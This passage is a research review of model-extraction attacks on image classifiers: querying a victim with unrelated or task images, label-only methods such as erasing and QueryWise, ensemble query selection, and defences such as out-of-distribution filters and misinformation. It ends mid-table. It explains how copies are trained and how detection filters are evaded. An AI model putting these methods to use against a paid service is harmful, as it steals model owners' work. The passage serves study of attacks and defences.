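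Even a good pool can cover some classes poorly. Atli and colleagues queried the CIFAR-10 victim with 100,000 ImageNet images, and it predicted deer and horse less often than the other classes. Relative to the victim, the copy did worst on these two. It recognised 84% of deer and 79% of horses, compared with 95% and 96% for the victim, or 0.88× and 0.82× the victim's accuracy. On the other eight classes, it reached 0.92× to 0.97×.

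Gaps of this kind are a modest problem on CIFAR-10. If the copy had done as well on deer and horses as its average on the other classes, its overall accuracy would have been about two points higher, which is less than a third of the difference between its accuracy and the victim's. The problem could be much larger with hundreds of classes, many of which the victim may hardly ever return. Atli and colleagues suggest that an attacker could add images for the rare classes or drop low-confidence ones, but they didn't test either.

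### Recognising unrelated queries

Unrelated photographs are easy to collect, but a service's operator can detect that they have nothing to do with the classifier's task. Customers of a bird classifier mostly send pictures of birds, so someone who sends it 100,000 pictures of kettles, sofas and lorries is using it for something else.

Atli and colleagues built a filter that classifies each picture as like or unlike the victim's training images before it reaches the victim. They trained it on the victim's own training images as examples of the first group and 90,000 ImageNet photographs as examples of the second. They tested it on the remaining 10,000 ImageNet photographs, on 20,000 from OpenImages, which they had not used in training, and on test images from the victim's task, which stood in for customers' pictures.

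The best design was also cheap. It runs each picture through a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet, whose weights stay fixed, and takes the list of features $h(x)$ that the network computes just before its class scores. A logistic regression then turns these into the probability that the picture doesn't belong:

$$P(\text{unrelated} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h(x) + b)}}$$

Only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ need training, which takes minutes on an ordinary processor once the features are available. On birds, this filter caught 93% of the attacker's queries and let through 93% of genuine bird photographs. A ResNet-34 trained from scratch caught 94% of the queries but let through only 80% of the genuine photographs.

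The table shows the results with ImageNet queries. Those with OpenImages queries were within three points of them on every task.

| Task | Attacker's queries caught | Genuine images let through |
|---|---|---|
| Eye disease | 99% | 99% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 96% |
| Birds | 93% | 93% |
| Objects (256 classes) | 63% | 56% |

The filter fails on the 256 objects because the customers' photographs and the attacker's look alike. It would reject 44% of the customers' photographs while catching 63% of the attacker's, and Atli and colleagues call it unsuitable for deployment there. Attacks are easiest to detect against classifiers with a narrow task, such as reading road signs, and hardest to detect against general-purpose ones.

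When attacks are rare, a filter with accuracy above 90% still raises many false alarms. Suppose a service that identifies birds receives 10,000 pictures, 100 of them from an attacker. The filter catches 93 of those but also flags 7% of the other 9,900, or 693 genuine pictures, so nearly nine out of ten flagged pictures come from customers. At 99%, the accuracy for traffic signs, half of the flagged pictures would come from customers. The genuine images in the test also came from the same dataset as the victim's training images, and real customers' photographs would vary more.

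To see what detection could achieve, the researchers assumed that the filter caught all the attacker's queries and that the service replied to each with the victim's probabilities in shuffled order. Relative accuracy fell to 0.40× on objects and eye disease, 0.26× on birds, 0.19× on traffic signs and 0.03× on CIFAR-10. These figures overstate the defence's effect, especially on objects, where the real filter would have missed more than a third of the queries and the service would have answered them correctly. The bird copy still got 20.1% of test images right, whereas random guessing among the 200 species would get 0.5%. Random answers couldn't have taught it that much, so the shuffling must have left some information in place, which the paper doesn't discuss.

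### Using the victim's own confidence

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) took up the same idea within about a month of that work, in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*. They observed that all existing attacks send out-of-distribution queries when the attacker lacks the victim's training data. Instead of a separate filter, their method uses the victim's highest probability, $y_{\max}$, and treats a picture as suspicious if this value is below a threshold $\tau$.

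The service then replies with a blend of the victim's true answer $f(x)$ and a wrong answer $\hat f(x)$ from a second network, which its owners have trained to give the correct class a low probability:

$$y' = (1 - \alpha) f(x) + \alpha \hat f(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\nu (y_{\max} - \tau)}}$$

With $\nu = 1000$, the value they used, this works almost like a switch. If the bird classifier's threshold were 0.9, the dog it scored at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) would get an $\alpha$ of practically 1 and a false answer, while a sparrow scored at 0.97 would get an $\alpha$ of practically 0 and the true answer.

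Kariyappa and Qureshi reported that the defence lowered the accuracy of copies by up to 40% while lowering the victim's accuracy for customers by less than 0.5%. They also compared it with Prediction Poisoning, an earlier defence from Orekondy's group that distorts every answer. On a set of 17 flower species, the victim's accuracy was 98.2% without any defence. When each defence was set so that customers got about 91% accuracy, the copy reached 63.6% under Prediction Poisoning and 14.3% under Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence.

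A network's confidence isn't always a good guide to whether a picture is of the kind it was trained to classify. Atli and colleagues tested a plain confidence check on their eye-disease victim, with the threshold set to let through 99% of genuine scans. It caught 1% of the attacker's queries, as many as flagging pictures at random would have caught. On birds, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the check caught between 28% and 48% at the same false-alarm rates as the filter. The eye-disease victim in Knockoff Nets had also been overconfident. Kariyappa and Qureshi reduced this problem by training their victims to be unsure about an extra set of unrelated images. To do the same, a service would have to retrain any classifier it already runs.

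### An attacker who has pictures of the task

Atli and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows what the service does could evade their filter by collecting pictures of the right kind from public datasets, search engines or data vendors. Those queries would look like a customer's, and the filter could do no better than chance. They regard this as a limit on every method that looks for out-of-distribution queries, and consider it unrealistic to assume that attackers lack suitable images. They therefore conclude that copying is a real threat, but mainly from a better-equipped attacker than the one in Knockoff Nets. To deter copying, they recommend watermarks and fingerprints, which help an owner prove that a model is a copy.

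They argued this point without running the attack, although Orekondy and colleagues had already shown that copies trained on the victim's own images reach 0.92× to 1.05× the victim's accuracy. The attack they describe is also less surprising, because the attacker no longer relies on unrelated photographs. Mei and colleagues object that someone with enough images from the victim's training distribution has no need to copy anything, which is true if the images are labelled. Someone with 100,000 unlabelled bird photographs still has to find out which species they show, and can get those labels from the victim for a dollar or two per thousand.

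By 2025, researchers working on defences were moving away from the assumption that attackers send unrelated images. *MISLEADER* (2025) proposes a defence that drops this assumption because attackers may have broad, task-relevant datasets of their own, and Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, assume that the attacker's images come from the same source as the victim's training data. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, keep a weaker version, assuming only that customers' queries resemble the training data more than attackers' queries do overall. They point out that the victim model rates some customers' pictures as more unusual than some of the attacker's. On CIFAR-10, a confidence check that accepted 95% of customers' pictures also accepted 34% of the attacker's, or 58% when the customers' pictures showed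 the same kinds of object but came from a different dataset. Judging each account by its 16 latest queries reduced this to about 1%, but only for attackers whose queries were unrelated to the task.

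## Why answers to unrelated images teach the task: explanations and experiments, 2020 to 2026

A copy that has learned to match a bird classifier's answers on pictures of kettles and sofas often matches its answers on pictures of birds too. The training procedure doesn't guarantee this, because the loss only measures the mismatch on the images the attacker sent.

### What a match on the pool guarantees

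Let $D$ be the set of images on which copy and victim disagree. Let $p(x)$ be the density of image $x$ among task images, $q(x)$ its density in the pool, and $r$ the largest value of $p(x)/q(x)$. Then

$$P_{\text{task}}(D) = \int_D \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, q(x)\, dx \;\le\; r \int_D q(x)\, dx = r\, P_{\text{pool}}(D)$$

Disagreement on the task is therefore at most $r$ times disagreement on the pool. Suppose one in 1,000 photographs in the pool shows a bird, and these birds are just like those in the task. Each bird picture is 1,000 times as common in the task as in the pool, so $r$ is 1,000. A copy that disagrees with the victim on every bird picture and no others disagrees on 0.1% of the pool and 100% of the task. If the pool contains nothing like the task images, $r$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

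In practice the guarantee becomes useless at a much smaller ratio, because copies match the original on fewer than 99.9% of their own training images. Distillation researchers call the original network the teacher and the network that learns from its outputs the student. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave a student the same architecture as its teacher and trained it on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, plus 50,000 synthetic images. The student agreed with the teacher on only 95% of its training images. With 5% disagreement, the bound is useless once the ratio reaches 20.

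The bound describes the worst case, and networks can do far better. In *The Augmented Image Prior*, Asano and Saeed (2021) cut a single photograph of a city into crops, then rotated, recoloured and mixed them. They trained students to match a teacher's probabilities on the resulting images. The photograph contained almost none of the teacher's classes, and the students started from random weights. In the table, the teacher is a ResNet-18 and the student is a double-width ResNet-50.

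| Task | Classes | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (STL-10) | 10 | 96.3% | 95.0% |
| Objects (part of ImageNet) | 100 | 89.6% | 88.5% |
| Flowers | 102 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| Scenes | 365 | 54.0% | 53.1% |
| Objects (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 69.5% | 69.0% |

An attacker couldn't expect to match these results. Asano and Saeed used only the teacher's outputs, but they queried it again each time they altered a crop. In their CIFAR experiments they went through the crops 1,000 times. With 50,000 crops, that would be 50 million queries, which would cost at least $50,000 at the prices Orekondy and colleagues quote. Asano and Saeed could also choose a teacher that produced better students. An ordinary ResNet-50 student reached 66.2% on ImageNet with the ResNet-18 teacher but only 55.5% with a ResNet-50 teacher.

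Since the pool offers no guarantee, success must come from the way networks generalise to images unlike those they trained on. There are four main explanations, and more than one can be true:

- Soft answers reveal which classes the victim treats as similar, even on images that belong to none of them.
- A varied pool draws out every class, so the copy gets examples of each.
- The copy fits the victim's whole function from images to outputs, not only its labels, so any image can help.
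- Victim and copy start from the same pretrained features, so the copy has little left to learn.

### Soft answers

Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021), in *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, copied a Fashion-MNIST clothing classifier using query images that left out whole classes. They drew the queries from the standard training set, which a real attacker might not have, but this let them test what a copy can learn from soft answers about classes missing from the queries. In a stricter version, they also removed every image that the victim gave more than a 10% probability of belonging to a missing class. The table shows how many test images of the missing classes the copy recognised.

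| Classes removed | Images of those classes removed | Images above 10% removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 79.6% |
| 3 | 90.6% | 75.5% |
| 8 | 68.7% | 16.9% |

In the last row, the copy trained only on shirts and bags but recognised more than two-thirds of the trousers, coats, sandals and other items it had never seen. This extends the result of Hinton and colleagues, whose small network learned about 3s from images of other digits. The drop to 16.9% suggests that most of the information came from images the victim found ambiguous, such as a shirt it scored partly as a coat. The stricter filter also left fewer images, which may explain some of the drop.

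The same mechanism can work with unrelated images. When Zhang and colleagues sent handwritten digits to a clothing classifier, the copy reached 66.7% accuracy.

Copying also works without soft answers, because enough labels together locate the border between two classes, as in the example of the sparrow and the gull. When Asano and Saeed repeated their experiment with only the teacher's top label, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 91.9% on CIFAR-10, from 68.7% to 60.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 69.0% to 43.8% on ImageNet. The drop grew with the number of classes, as Atli and colleagues had suggested, but a student that classifies 43.8% of images correctly across 1,000 classes has still learned a great deal from labels for pieces of a city image.

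### A varied pool

Asano and Saeed also varied the photograph. On CIFAR-100, students trained on crops of a picture full of animals reached 66.1% accuracy, compared with 64.9% for the city, 57.9% for a bridge, 39.7% for a Hubble telescope image and 19.5% for random noise. Across 23 more photographs, accuracy tended to rise with the size of the compressed file, which is larger for pictures with more detail. On ImageNet, the student trained on the noise image stayed at the guessing rate of 0.1%.

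They also report that crops of the city picture taught ImageNet better than crops of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, but that comparison used a ResNet-18 teacher for the city and a ResNet-50 teacher for the photographs. With a ResNet-50 teacher for both, the photographs scored 50.9% after 50 passes and the city picture scored 45.6%. Leaving the photographs uncropped raised their score to 62.5%. One detailed picture can therefore replace many photographs, but more variety still helps.

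Variety in the images could help by giving the student examples of every class or by exposing it to more kinds of shape and texture. Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020), in *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, tried to isolate the effect of class coverage. They ran unrelated images through a teacher and kept roughly the same number for each class it predicted. The transfer set stayed about as large as the teacher's training set, and the student learned from soft answers. The table shows accuracy when images were not altered during training. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

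| Images | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 81.6% | 33.5% | 14.4% | 2.1% |
| Noise, balanced | 92.9% | 70.2% | 31.3% | 5.4% |
| House numbers | 97.8% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 17.6% |
| House numbers and TinyImageNet, balanced | 98.8% | 81.6% | 64.9% | 45.2% |
| Teacher's accuracy | 99.3% | 90.8% | 83.0% | 79.1% |

The results for noise on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 are the clearest evidence for class coverage, because Nayak and colleagues changed only which noise images they kept. Balancing those images across classes more than doubled accuracy on clothing and CIFAR-10, but noise still wasn't a good substitute for photographs, so coverage is only part of the explanation.

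The 24-point gain from balancing house numbers on CIFAR-10 is less informative, because the researchers balanced the set by adding TinyImageNet photographs. TinyImageNet alone, without balancing, scored 66.9%, and filling its gaps with house numbers raised that to 70.6%. Balancing therefore added about four points, and most of the gain came from better pictures. The digit scores for house numbers aren't evidence about unrelated images either, since house numbers are digits.

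TinyImageNet may share some classes with CIFAR-10, so Nayak and colleagues replaced it with pictures that don't. With random alterations during training, a student trained on house numbers and celebrity faces reached 75.9% accuracy, and adding fruit and vegetables raised this to 76.3%. House numbers and CIFAR-100 pictures from non-overlapping classes gave 79.1%, which is 0.95 times the teacher's accuracy and almost the same as TinyImageNet's 79.2%. The researchers had to query the teacher with more images than they kept, so an attacker would pay for the discarded ones too.

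In another test, they fixed the transfer set at about 10,000 images and varied the number of CIFAR-10 classes it covered. They assigned each unrelated image to the class the teacher ranked highest.

| Classes covered | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 19.6% | 34.5% | 46.1% | 58.9% | 71.2% |
| Unrelated images | 23.4% | 26.5% | 32.1% | 39.1% | 44.4% |

With CIFAR-10 images, the student's accuracy was always below the share of classes it had seen, so there is no sign that soft answers taught it the missing ones. This conflicts with the clothing result of Zhang and colleagues. Perhaps a cat picture contains less information about trucks than a shirt picture does about coats. But with unrelated images from two classes, the student scored above 20%, so it must have recognised some images from other classes.

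Even when all ten classes were present, the copy trained on unrelated images scored 27 points lower than the one trained on real images. An attacker who gets answers for every class therefore still ends up with a worse copy by sending unrelated images, unless extra queries can make up the difference.

### Fitting the whole function

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation: A good teacher is patient and consistent*, treat distillation as matching the student's function to the teacher's. In ordinary training, the label "cat" may no longer fit a badly distorted picture of a cat. In function matching, the teacher sees the same distorted picture as the student, so its answer is correct by definition and the student can learn from it. Beyer and colleagues blended random pairs of pictures and trained for up to a million passes over the data without overfitting.

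If this is what happens, any image should be useful. Beyer and colleagues tested this by distilling a classifier of 37 pet breeds using only photographs of food. The student reached roughly 30% accuracy, compared with about 3% for guessing. With ImageNet photographs, which include many dogs and cats, it did as well or almost as well as with pet photographs, though it could need much longer training. The food photographs are numerous but all show the same sort of thing, so the student's low accuracy with them also fits the explanation based on variety.

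Beyer and colleagues gave the teacher and the student the same altered picture at every step. When they instead stored one answer per picture and reused it, the students overfitted and scored lower. An attacker who pays for each answer will usually have to reuse answers, which is another reason distillation results may overstate what copying can achieve.

Evidence from Stanton and colleagues suggests that students don't reproduce their teacher's whole function even under favourable conditions. Their teacher was a group of five ResNet-56 networks trained on CIFAR-100, and they distilled it into a single ResNet-56 using the training images with various alterations. The best student agreed with the teacher on 86% of test images. A student of a different, independently trained teacher often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much, so much of the agreement came from both being right. *Revisiting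 Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students gained more from distillation when they agreed more with their teacher, but that agreement always fell short of 100%.

When Stanton and colleagues added random noise or house numbers to the training images, the students got worse on every measure. This doesn't contradict the other experiments, because these students already had pictures of the task, and unrelated images can still teach a student that has nothing better to learn from.

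A copy can therefore be accurate without matching the victim everywhere. It needs to generalise from the pool to the task in roughly the same way as the victim, and a similar architecture may help. Zhang and colleagues sent white noise to three clothing classifiers and trained copies with three different architectures on the soft answers. When the victim was LeNet, a small convolutional network, the LeNet copy reached 62.6%, while the other two copies reached only 23.6% and 25.1%. The matching architecture was also best for the other two victims, although the AlexNet copy of AlexNet reached only 23.7%. Answers to noise leave most of the victim's function undetermined, so the copy's behaviour on other inputs depends on its own tendencies.

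### Shared pretrained features

Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of pretraining by repeating the Knockoff Nets attack on a classifier of 256 object classes, using 10,000 images from the victim's own dataset. The victim had been pretrained on ImageNet and had an accuracy of 78.4%. A ResNet-34 copy that was also pretrained on ImageNet reached 78.1%, but the same architecture trained from random weights reached only 20.1%. They infer that shared pretraining gives the attacker substantial knowledge of the victim.

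The comparison doesn't show that, because it varied whether the copy was pretrained, not whether the copy and the victim shared their pretraining. Ten thousand photographs is about 39 per class, probably too few to train a ResNet-34 from scratch even with correct labels. More queries also closed much of the gap in another of their tests, where a randomly initialised ResNet-50 copying an ImageNet classifier scored 18.1% with 100,000 queries and 77.8%, or 0.92×, with a million.

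In *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021), the attacker first works out which public pretrained network the victim was built on, then builds the copy on the same one. With at least 10,000 queries, these copies beat copies of the same architecture trained from scratch on both accuracy and agreement with the victim. But in *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), pretrained copies also scored well when the victim had a different architecture and no pretraining, so at least part of the benefit comes from having good features rather than the victim's features.

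Neither is essential, since Asano and Saeed's student models learned the task starting from random weights. Beyer and colleagues found that pretraining a student raised its ImageNet accuracy by more than two points in short runs, made no difference at 1,200 passes and slightly lowered it at 4,800. Pretraining seems to save queries and computing time, which matters much more to an attacker limited to 60,000 queries than to a researcher with no limit.

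### Shared initial weights

A student network can learn much of its teacher's task by matching outputs unrelated to that task, if both networks start from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), a paper by Cloud, Le and colleagues mainly about language models, describes an experiment with handwritten digits. The teacher was a small network with ten outputs for the digits and three auxiliary outputs with no meaning, and it was trained only to classify the digits. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and learned to match only the auxiliary outputs. It still classified more than 50% of test digits correctly, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026).

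*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reports 100 runs of this experiment with images of random noise. Accuracy averaged 55.3% and ranged from 26.3% to 76.0%. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a version in which the student reached 75.2% when it started from the teacher's initial weights, but only 9.5%, about the guessing rate, when it started from different ones.

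Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains the effect for a single step. In simplified form, suppose the teacher takes one small training step from the shared weights $\theta_0$. Its weights change by $\Delta = -\varepsilon g$, where $g$ is the gradient of its loss on the digits and $\varepsilon$ the step size. The student is still at $\theta_0$ and tries to match the teacher's outputs on an image, which may be noise. If the matrix $J$ describes how those outputs respond to small changes in the weights, teacher and student differ by about $J\Delta$. One step of size $\eta$ on the squared error then moves the student by

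$$s = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta$$

To first order, this changes the student's loss on the digits by

$$g \cdot s = -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\, \Delta \cdot s = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2$$

which is never positive. The student therefore gets better at digits, or at worst stays the same, whatever the image shows. If it starts from other weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's for reasons that have nothing to do with digits, and the argument fails.

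Real training takes many steps, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees nothing once the teacher has moved far from its starting point. Kitkana and Arora measured this case and found that the student's updates favoured the digit task on 78% of steps, though only very slightly. When they removed the component favouring the digit task from each update, the student matched the auxiliary outputs just as well but its digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, so this small bias taught it the digits.

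The theorem applies only loosely to the attacks in Copycat CNN and Knockoff Nets. Many of the victims started from the same public weights as their copies, but victim and copy each get a new, random last layer. At first, their outputs differ mainly because of those layers rather than what the victim has learned. Li and colleagues found that the learning passed through the earlier layers, which an attacker can share, but in their experiment the last layer also started out the same. The theorem applies even less well to label-only answers, which hide any small change in the outputs that doesn't alter the top class.

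Noise also worked better in the version by Li and colleagues, where the student learned more from noise than from real digits. The copies that Pal and colleagues trained on noise mostly failed because the victim gave nearly all of it the same few labels. This problem doesn't arise with auxiliary outputs, since they don't represent classes.

Starting from the teacher's initial weights also doesn't necessarily help a student that can learn from ordinary images and class outputs. Stanton and colleagues gave ten students their teacher's initial weights and trained them on CIFAR-100. Their agreement with the teacher was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% for students that started from random weights. In language models, shared initial weights may not be necessary even for the subliminal effect, since *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models with different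 initial weights and architectures.

Stanton and colleagues started students from a blend of the teacher's final weights and random weights. Once the teacher's share reached 37.5%, the student came to agree with the teacher on nearly all its training images. A victim fine-tuned from public weights may end up close to them, so a copy that starts from the same weights would already be near the victim's final ones. This would help explain why attacks on pretrained victims work so well, and it is consistent with the weaker results Atli and colleagues got against victims trained from scratch. Testing the idea would require measuring how far fine-tuning moves a victim's weights and comparing copies that start from the same public network with copies that start from a different but equally good one.

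## Fewer queries and label-only answers, 2020 to 2025

Good pretrained features reduce the number of answers a copy needs, but a service can still be hard to copy if it returns only labels and limits how many pictures a customer can send. With labels alone, the bird copy in the 2019 reproduction of Knockoff Nets kept just a third of its accuracy. Later researchers tried to make up for the limited answers by training the copy on pictures they never sent to the victim, altering pictures to get a second label from it, or looking for better ways to choose pictures or train the copy.

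### Training on pictures that were never sent

An attacker with a million photographs but only 5,000 queries has to leave nearly all the photographs unlabelled. Semi-supervised learning can still use them, because it trains a network on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, often by having the network predict the missing labels and then training it on those predictions.

Jagielski and colleagues tried this on two victim models, one trained on house numbers and one on CIFAR-10. They used MixMatch, which combines guessed labels with altered versions of the pictures. The table shows the copy's accuracy when it was trained only on the queried pictures and when it was also trained on the rest of the pool.

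| Queries | House numbers: queried only | House numbers: whole pool | CIFAR-10: queried only | CIFAR-10: whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 79.3% | 95.8% | 53.4% | 88.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 96.9% | 73.5% | 90.6% |
| 4,000 | 94.3% | 97.1% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Victim | 97.4% | | 95.8% | |

With 250 queries, the CIFAR-10 copy reached 0.92× the victim's accuracy and did better than a copy trained on 4,000 queried pictures alone. But the pool was the victim's training set without its labels, so every unqueried picture showed one of the ten classes. One person could also label 250 such pictures by hand in about an hour, so querying the victim has little advantage here.

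The gain was much smaller on a harder task. The victim was a network trained on a billion Instagram pictures, which scored 84.2% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The attacker queried it with about 130,000 pictures, a tenth of the ImageNet training set. The copy also learned to tell whether a picture was upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This task needs no labels, so it could also use the pictures the attacker hadn't queried. Training on the same tenth with ImageNet's own labels gave 61.2%. Adding the rotation task with the unqueried pictures raised this to 62.5%, and replacing the labels with the victim's answers raised it to 64.5%, the best copy's score.

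### Erasing part of a picture

When an attacker receives only a label, they can't see which class the victim model ranked second. *Black-Box Dissector* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an ImageNet photograph that a bird classifier scored at 0.14 for Anna's hummingbird and 0.12 for common yellowthroat. The attacker sees only the label "Anna's hummingbird". If the attacker covers the part of the picture that looks like a hummingbird and sends the picture again, the victim may return "common yellowthroat".

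The attacker can't see which part that is, so the method uses the copy to estimate it:

1. Train a copy on the labels received so far, and compute a heatmap of the pixels that most influenced its top class for each picture.
2. Cover a rectangle with random pixel values, placing it at random but favouring the hot areas. Do this several times and keep the version that most reduces the copy's probability for the victim's original label.
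3. Among these altered pictures, send the victim those for which the copy is most confident in its own prediction.
4. Train the copy on both the original and the altered pictures.

If the altered picture gets a different label, the attacker has learned about another class. If the label stays the same, the copy was probably relying on the wrong part of the picture, and training on both versions helps correct that. Each altered picture uses a query that could have labelled a new photograph.

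The method also uses pictures that the attacker never sends to the target classifier. It makes several versions of each picture with random parts covered, averages the current copy's predictions for them, and trains the next copy on that average.

Wang and colleagues attacked four ResNet-34 classifiers with 30,000 queries that returned only labels, using images from a pool of 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They ran the original Knockoff Nets code as their baseline. K-center is the ActiveThief strategy that selects images with unusual predictions.

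| Method | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Objects (256 classes) | Birds (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | 74.4% | 84.5% | 55.3% | 28.0% |
| Best ActiveThief strategy | 75.6% | 89.9% | 58.8% | 34.6% |
| Erasing, random pictures | 80.5% | 91.6% | 61.4% | 36.3% |
| Erasing, K-center | 79.3% | 90.7% | 63.8% | 44.4% |
| Victim | 91.6% | 96.5% | 78.4% | 77.1% |

Erasing helped on every task, but selection helped only on tasks with many classes, probably because random pictures already cover ten classes well. The copy of the bird classifier still reached only 0.58× the victim's accuracy, so the method makes up for only part of the loss from not seeing probabilities.

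The researchers also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with parts removed. Accuracy fell from 80.5% to 76.1% without the heatmap-guided erasing. Erasing random areas instead gave 77.1%, so using the heatmap to choose the areas helped more than erasing itself. Leaving out the training on averaged predictions lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. Doubling the weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that limits overfitting, recovered most of that loss and brought accuracy to 80.1%.

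Training on averaged predictions helped more when the victim gave false answers. Wang and colleagues tested it against the defence by Kariyappa and Qureshi, which gives false answers to customers who send unfamiliar pictures. At the strictest setting, the copy scored 74.4% with this training and 61.8% without it, compared with 55.0% for Knockoff Nets. That setting lowered the victim's accuracy to 85.1%.

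They then used ImageNet photographs to copy a waste classifier sold through Amazon's AWS Marketplace. On 2,527 test pictures of rubbish, the copy was 12.6 and 7.3 percentage points more accurate than copies made with two earlier methods.

### QueryWise and medical victims

*Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (Raj, Swaika and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of queried labels to 5,000. Its method, QueryWise, also learns from unqueried pictures, but it uses stricter criteria for accepting guessed labels.

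The attacker first trains a copy, the anchor, on the queried pictures in the usual way, then freezes it. Next, the attacker trains the final copy on the whole pool. For queried pictures, the final copy learns from the victim's label and the anchor's probabilities. For the others, it learns from the anchor and a third network, the teacher, but only where the anchor gives some class a probability above 0.95.

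The teacher starts out identical to the anchor and then slowly follows the final copy. After each training step, its weights become

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + 0.001\,\theta_{\text{copy}}$$

A single bad batch therefore hardly affects the teacher, and the anchor keeps the final copy close to what was learned from the victim's labels. QueryWise also gives more weight in the loss to classes that the victim rarely returned.

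Raj and colleagues tested the method on six natural-image classifiers, using a pool that they don't name. They also ran the erasing method.

| Victim's task | Random | Random + erasing | Random + QueryWise | K-center | K-center + QueryWise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 80.6% | 27.5% | 80.0% | 71.9% | 85.1% |
| House numbers | 67.5% | 58.9% | 70.8% | 72.8% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.9% | 47.0% | 73.1% | 68.0% | 74.9% |
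| Objects (256) | 39.8% | 40.6% | 45.2% | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Birds (200) | 14.7% | 16.0% | 14.7% | 18.6% | 20.2% |
| Scenes (67) | 33.4% | 34.4% | 36.1% | 40.4% | 42.2% |

QueryWise improved on K-center for all six tasks and on random querying for four. It did not improve the random bird copy. Five thousand queries give an average of only 25 labels per species, so the anchor's predictions for birds were probably poor, and training a copy on wrong predictions doesn't help it much, even if there are many of them.

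The erasing method did worse than plain random querying on three tasks and only slightly better on the others. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it had been ahead at every budget from 100 to 30,000 queries, so the smaller budget alone doesn't explain the difference.

The paper focuses on the medical victims, one of which detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images. The attacker's pool was 15,800 frames from public ultrasound videos of the gallbladder, so this attack tests small budgets rather than unrelated images. Raj and colleagues consider natural photographs ill-suited to copying medical victims because they look so different from medical images. The retina copies in Knockoff Nets show that such photographs can be of some use, but those attacks used soft answers and 60,000 queries.

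| Copy's network | Random | Random + QueryWise |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.4% | 71.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 69.7% | 70.5% |
| ViT | 62.3% | 65.6% |
| DeiT | 71.3% | 77.0% |

The victim scored 90.2%. All four networks improved, but the percentages correspond to a test set of 122 images, so each gain amounts to between one and seven images. Raj and colleagues stress that the best copy was more accurate than two radiologists, who scored 70.0% and 68.3%. The copy detected 90% of the cancers, compared with 71% and 73% for the radiologists, but it correctly cleared fewer of the patients without cancer, 76% compared with 87% and 81%.

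On the other medical victim, which detects COVID-19 and pneumonia in lung ultrasound, QueryWise lowered the copy's accuracy from 66.0% to 63.9%. The copy recognised 33% of COVID-19 images, down from 40%. Its agreement with the victim rose by less than a percentage point.

### Choosing pictures with several copies

ActiveThief chooses pictures using one copy's predictions, which may be poor in the early rounds. In *Army of Thieves*, Jindal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained five copies with different architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet, and sent the victim the pictures on which the copies disagreed.

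Each copy votes for one class. If $v_k$ is the share of votes for class $k$, the score of a picture is the entropy of the votes:

$$H = -\sum_k v_k \ln v_k$$

Suppose the victim is the bird classifier with three classes, and the attacker is considering three pictures.

| Votes for sparrow, gull, warbler | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 0 | $-1 \ln 1$ | 0 |
| 3, 2, 0 | $-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4)$ | 0.67 |
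| 2, 2, 1 | $-(0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.2 \ln 0.2)$ | 1.05 |

The attacker sends the third picture first because, whatever label comes back, at least three of the five copies will have predicted a different one and will learn from it.

Jindal and colleagues also tried a second score, which averages the copies' probabilities and takes the entropy of the average. If all five copies give a kettle the probabilities (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), they all vote for sparrow and the vote score is 0. The averaged score is 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10, so it would select the kettle. The vote score therefore avoids some pictures that are merely unfamiliar to every copy. It is also coarse, since five votes can produce only seven different scores, and many of the 1.2 million pictures in the pool must tie.

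The attacker had a budget of 30,000 label-only queries, set aside 3,000 for checking the copies, and used the rest in ten rounds of 2,700. The victims were ResNet-34s. The attacker combined the five copies' predictions by majority vote. The last two rows of the table show the best accuracy that two of the copies reached individually.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Objects (256) | Birds (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
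| Random pictures | 75.6% | 43.0% | 59.0% | 33.8% |
| Five copies, vote score | 82.9% | 47.9% | 64.8% | 33.3% |
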